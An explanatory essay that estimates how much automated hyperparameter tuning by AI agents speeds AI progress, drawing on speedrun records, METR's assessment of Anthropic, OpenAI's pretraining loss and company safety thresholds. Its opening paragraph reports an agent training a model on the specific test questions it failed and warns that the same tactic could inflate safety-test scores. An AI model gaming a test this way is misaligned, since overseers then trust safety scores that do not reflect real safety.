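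An agent that can read the safety test may train the model to pass it. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 studied individual questions that its model had got wrong and wrote training data to fix those specific errors. The same approach to a safety test would raise the score without making the model much safer in situations the test doesn't cover. Developers can hide the final test, as AI4AI-Bench does, but then the agent has to tune for safety using a different and possibly less accurate measure.

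## What automated tuning adds to the pace of AI progress

Karpathy's agent cut the training time of a small language model by 11%, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's by 1%. The effect of such gains on the overall pace of AI progress depends on how much better settings can still improve a training recipe, and on how much of AI research consists of tuning.

### The case for a small effect

Near the best value of a hyperparameter, the loss follows roughly a parabola:

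excess loss ≈ c (x − x\*)²

Here x is the logarithm of the setting, x\* is its best value, and c measures how sensitive the loss is to it. Halving the error in x therefore removes three quarters of the excess loss. Suppose a learning rate four times too high raises the loss by 0.040. At twice the best value the excess is 0.010, and at 1.4 times it is 0.0025. Halving the error once more would lower the loss by only 0.0019, not much more than the seed noise of 0.0013 on the NanoGPT speedrun. Tuning a fixed recipe therefore soon yields little further improvement, however good the tuner.

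The time that automation saves has a limit too. If tuning takes up a share p of research labour and becomes s times as fast, the whole work speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p / s)

If tuning takes 10% of the time spent on AI development, eliminating that time would make development at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. Making tuning ten times as fast would already give a speedup of 1.10. The 10% is only an example, but even at 30% the limit would be 1.43.

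Trials also need GPUs, which automation does not supply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress means better training methods, not more or faster chips, and research compute is the computing power used for experiments. If automation frees a tenth of the labour but the company has no more GPUs, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.11^0.55, or only about 1.06. Better search methods can also save compute. If tuning used a fifth of the research compute and early stopping halved that, the savings would speed up progress by about another 5%.

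These limits assume that researchers do the same amount of tuning as before, but people usually do more of a task when it takes less effort. METR (2026) applied this reasoning to coding after Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If each result still needs the same amount of other work, output can at most double. If extra coding can partly make up for less of the other work, as in a standard economic model, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. These are Thomas Kwa's assumptions, and others at METR disagree with them.

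If tuning is 10% of labour, the same model gives a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26, for ten times as much tuning. This is probably too optimistic, because the parabola limits what extra tuning can achieve on any one recipe, and ten times as many trials would need far more compute.

### The case for a larger effect

Laboratories keep changing their training recipes, and a new optimiser, architecture or dataset changes which hyperparameters work best. The excess loss that tuning had removed then comes back, and an automatic tuner can remove it again. This happens more often the faster a laboratory changes its methods.

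Tuning can also affect which methods researchers keep using. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves every weight by the learning rate times its gradient, was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite later work that found only a very small gap between the two once SGD had the right hyperparameters. In their own experiments, they found SGD nearly impossible to scale with batches larger than 128. They also do not rule out that "golden" hyperparameters could narrow the gap between other old and new methods.

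A tuner that tested every idea with well-chosen hyperparameters could save some that researchers would otherwise drop, as Prime Intellect's agents may have done with SOAP. The labour-share calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts only the hours spent on tuning. Nobody knows how many good ideas have failed because of poor tuning, so the benefit could be negligible or very large.

Small gains also multiply. Twenty changes that each make training 2% more efficient would together make it 49% more efficient (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49), but improvements often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several changes to a language model, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold rise expected from multiplying the separate gains. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two thirds of the expected gain. If the twenty small changes overlapped to the same degree, the total gain would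 be about 30%.

### What made the NanoGPT speedrun faster

Every speedrun record comes with its code, which makes the speedrun a rare chance to measure how much small changes contribute. METR used Claude Code to help classify all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
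|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Simple use of a library, hyperparameter tuning | Lowering a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15 |
| Moderate | Adaptations that need expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
| Deep | New ideas, or unexpected borrowings from other fields | Adding learned values for pairs of tokens to each layer |
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimiser |

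Shallow and moderate changes together gave a speed-up of about 21 times. Since speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the shallow and moderate changes account for

ln 21 / ln 31 ≈ 89%

of the progress. This supports the view that many small improvements can add up to a lot, but only part of the 89% is tuning. The shallow class also includes upgrades to PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. One of METR's examples of a simple but valuable change is a switch to a newly released attention library, which gave a 30% speed-up. TPE could have found the lower cap on the output scores, but not the library.

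Much of the progress also came from catching up with published research. Techniques that contestants took directly from that research gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, techniques they adapted gave a 3.0-fold speed-up, and ideas invented in the contest gave a 1.6-fold speed-up. A leading laboratory presumably uses most published techniques already, so it could not repeat the largest of these gains.

Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. The one closest to tuning came from Dualverse AI's system, Station, which raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter texts. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring the window-size setting, a bug that people had missed for months. None of the four records was deep or a breakthrough, but they looked much like recent human entries. METR does not know how much people directed these systems, how many attempts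 failed or how much compute they used, so the records are weak evidence of what AI can contribute.

METR later tested how far agents get on the speedrun alone. It estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the level of spending up to which the agent makes the same progress as people more cheaply. According to The Decoder, the horizons reached only the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did much better than both in Prime Intellect's experiment, so the estimates are probably already too low.

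### Gains that grow with scale

The speedrun trains a very small model, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that different improvements matter most at large scale. They measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one needs C / f(C). The gain may depend on C, so a method that helps little in a small run can help much more in a large one.

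They first tested individual changes on a small transformer. Most gave gains of less than 2, and the differences between common learning-rate schedules were negligible. They then trained models of several sizes and extrapolated the results to the compute of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 × | 72% |
| A better balance of model size and data | 3.7 × | 16% |
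| All changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 × | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 × | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the progress, and at least one of them, replacing the LSTM with the transformer, was not tuning. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. An agent that ranks ideas on five-minute runs would underestimate an improvement whose advantage grows in this way, and might reject it.

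The second change is closer to tuning than the table suggests. In 2020, a widely used rule was to spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow equally. Model size is a hyperparameter, so this corrected a badly chosen setting. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small size of the test models and partly to using the same warmup length in every run. Better tuning might have caught the error earlier, but the two rules give similar results at the scale of the original experiments, so someone would still have had to pay for larger ones.

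The exact shares are uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the estimate for 2023 models is a very long extrapolation, and the analysis leaves out improvements in training data. An earlier estimate of the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000 times, 6.5 times as much as this reconstruction. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, tokenisers or many small innovations could explain the difference, and tuning could be one of those innovations.

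If progress depends on growing compute, AI systems that improve training methods on a fixed number of chips will achieve less than past trends suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this correction is small, because companies probably compare each new method with one from only a few months or a year before. In an invented example, a company trains this year's model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, an apparent 3.3-fold gain. Testing the new methods at last year's smaller scale gives a 2.5-fold gain, which is still substantial. Only the companies can say whether the real numbers look like this.

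### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The most detailed outside study of a company's overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

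The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other developers, the factor fell to 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. That share covers every kind of assistance, so tuning can account for only part of it. It is hard to tell how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The labour-share calculation gives a rough estimate. If tuning had been 10% of the work and agents had taken over all of it, the speed-up of 1.06 to 1.11 would explain between 8% and 15% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Rescued ideas could raise this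 figure, and any tuning that was already automatic before October 2025 would lower it.

Others doubt that AI deserves 80% of the credit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Tadepalli points to research compute, which is used for experiments, including tuning trials. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of this compute. In Greenblatt's model, labour alone would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress, but if research compute also doubles, doubling labour is enough. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

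*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, raises a more basic objection. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models had no such jump until late 2025, so the acceleration METR measured could be the same one-off change arriving later. If so, automation of any kind, including automated tuning, would explain little of that acceleration.

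Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the acceleration as evidence against the most extreme version of the compute argument, in which more research labour hardly helps unless training compute also grows faster. A shortage of compute could still limit the speed-up later. For automated tuning, that limit may matter more, since agents can already propose far more trials than a company has GPUs to run.

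### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

Pretraining loss should be a more direct sign of better tuning, because it is often the quantity that tuners minimise. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

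A loss curve cannot show how much of this drop came from better settings, more compute or better data. But it would probably take many corrections of ordinary tuning mistakes to account for it. In the Tsinghua experiments on learning rates, a poorly extrapolated rate raised the loss by 0.0066, which is about 15 days of progress at OpenAI's new pace. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ.

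Another plausible explanation does not involve automation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of saved-up human research and a large stock of unused compute all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. Bad hyperparameters may have been among the problems OpenAI had to solve, but there is no public evidence of this.

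The older data fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, while the finished models became much better. Most of the improvement in those years therefore came from post-training. The measurement is imperfect because OpenAI's test sample is small and a change of tokeniser may have affected the comparison between older and newer models.

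### Google DeepMind and two rejected papers

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One Gemini model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, not to tuning or any other form of automation.

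About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the gains were very recent or Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely. A measured index seems better evidence than an interview remark.

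Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do more than the engineering by giving them two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few for a success rate, and the study did not measure tuning separately. Still, its results and those of InnovationEval, where the best agent achieved 15% of a human method's gain, suggest that running experiments was not the main obstacle, and faster tuning does not help much if the question or the interpretation is wrong.

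### Acceleration in company safety policies

AI companies have written policies that define dangerous levels of capability. They promise to add safeguards, or to argue more fully that the risk is low, once a model reaches one of these levels. Several policies cover the ability to do AI research, because models could improve faster than the methods for testing and controlling them. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's policy gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of such a level. OpenAI's most severe level that year was developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

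These thresholds apply to the total speed of progress, whatever its source. If the effect of automating tuning is as small as the labour-share calculation suggests, a company could automate it completely without reaching a threshold. But a company already close to one might cross it because of gains from tuning.

The total speed-up from AI has proved difficult to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up, but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document, where it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators, but the uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful.

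METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

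On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet the threshold. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it does not mention tuning as a cause.

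A limit on pretraining loss would be easier to check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on such limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In December 2026, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A better learning rate in pretraining would bring a company closer to the limit, but an agent that found better settings for reinforcement learning could make the finished model much more capable without changing the pretraining loss.
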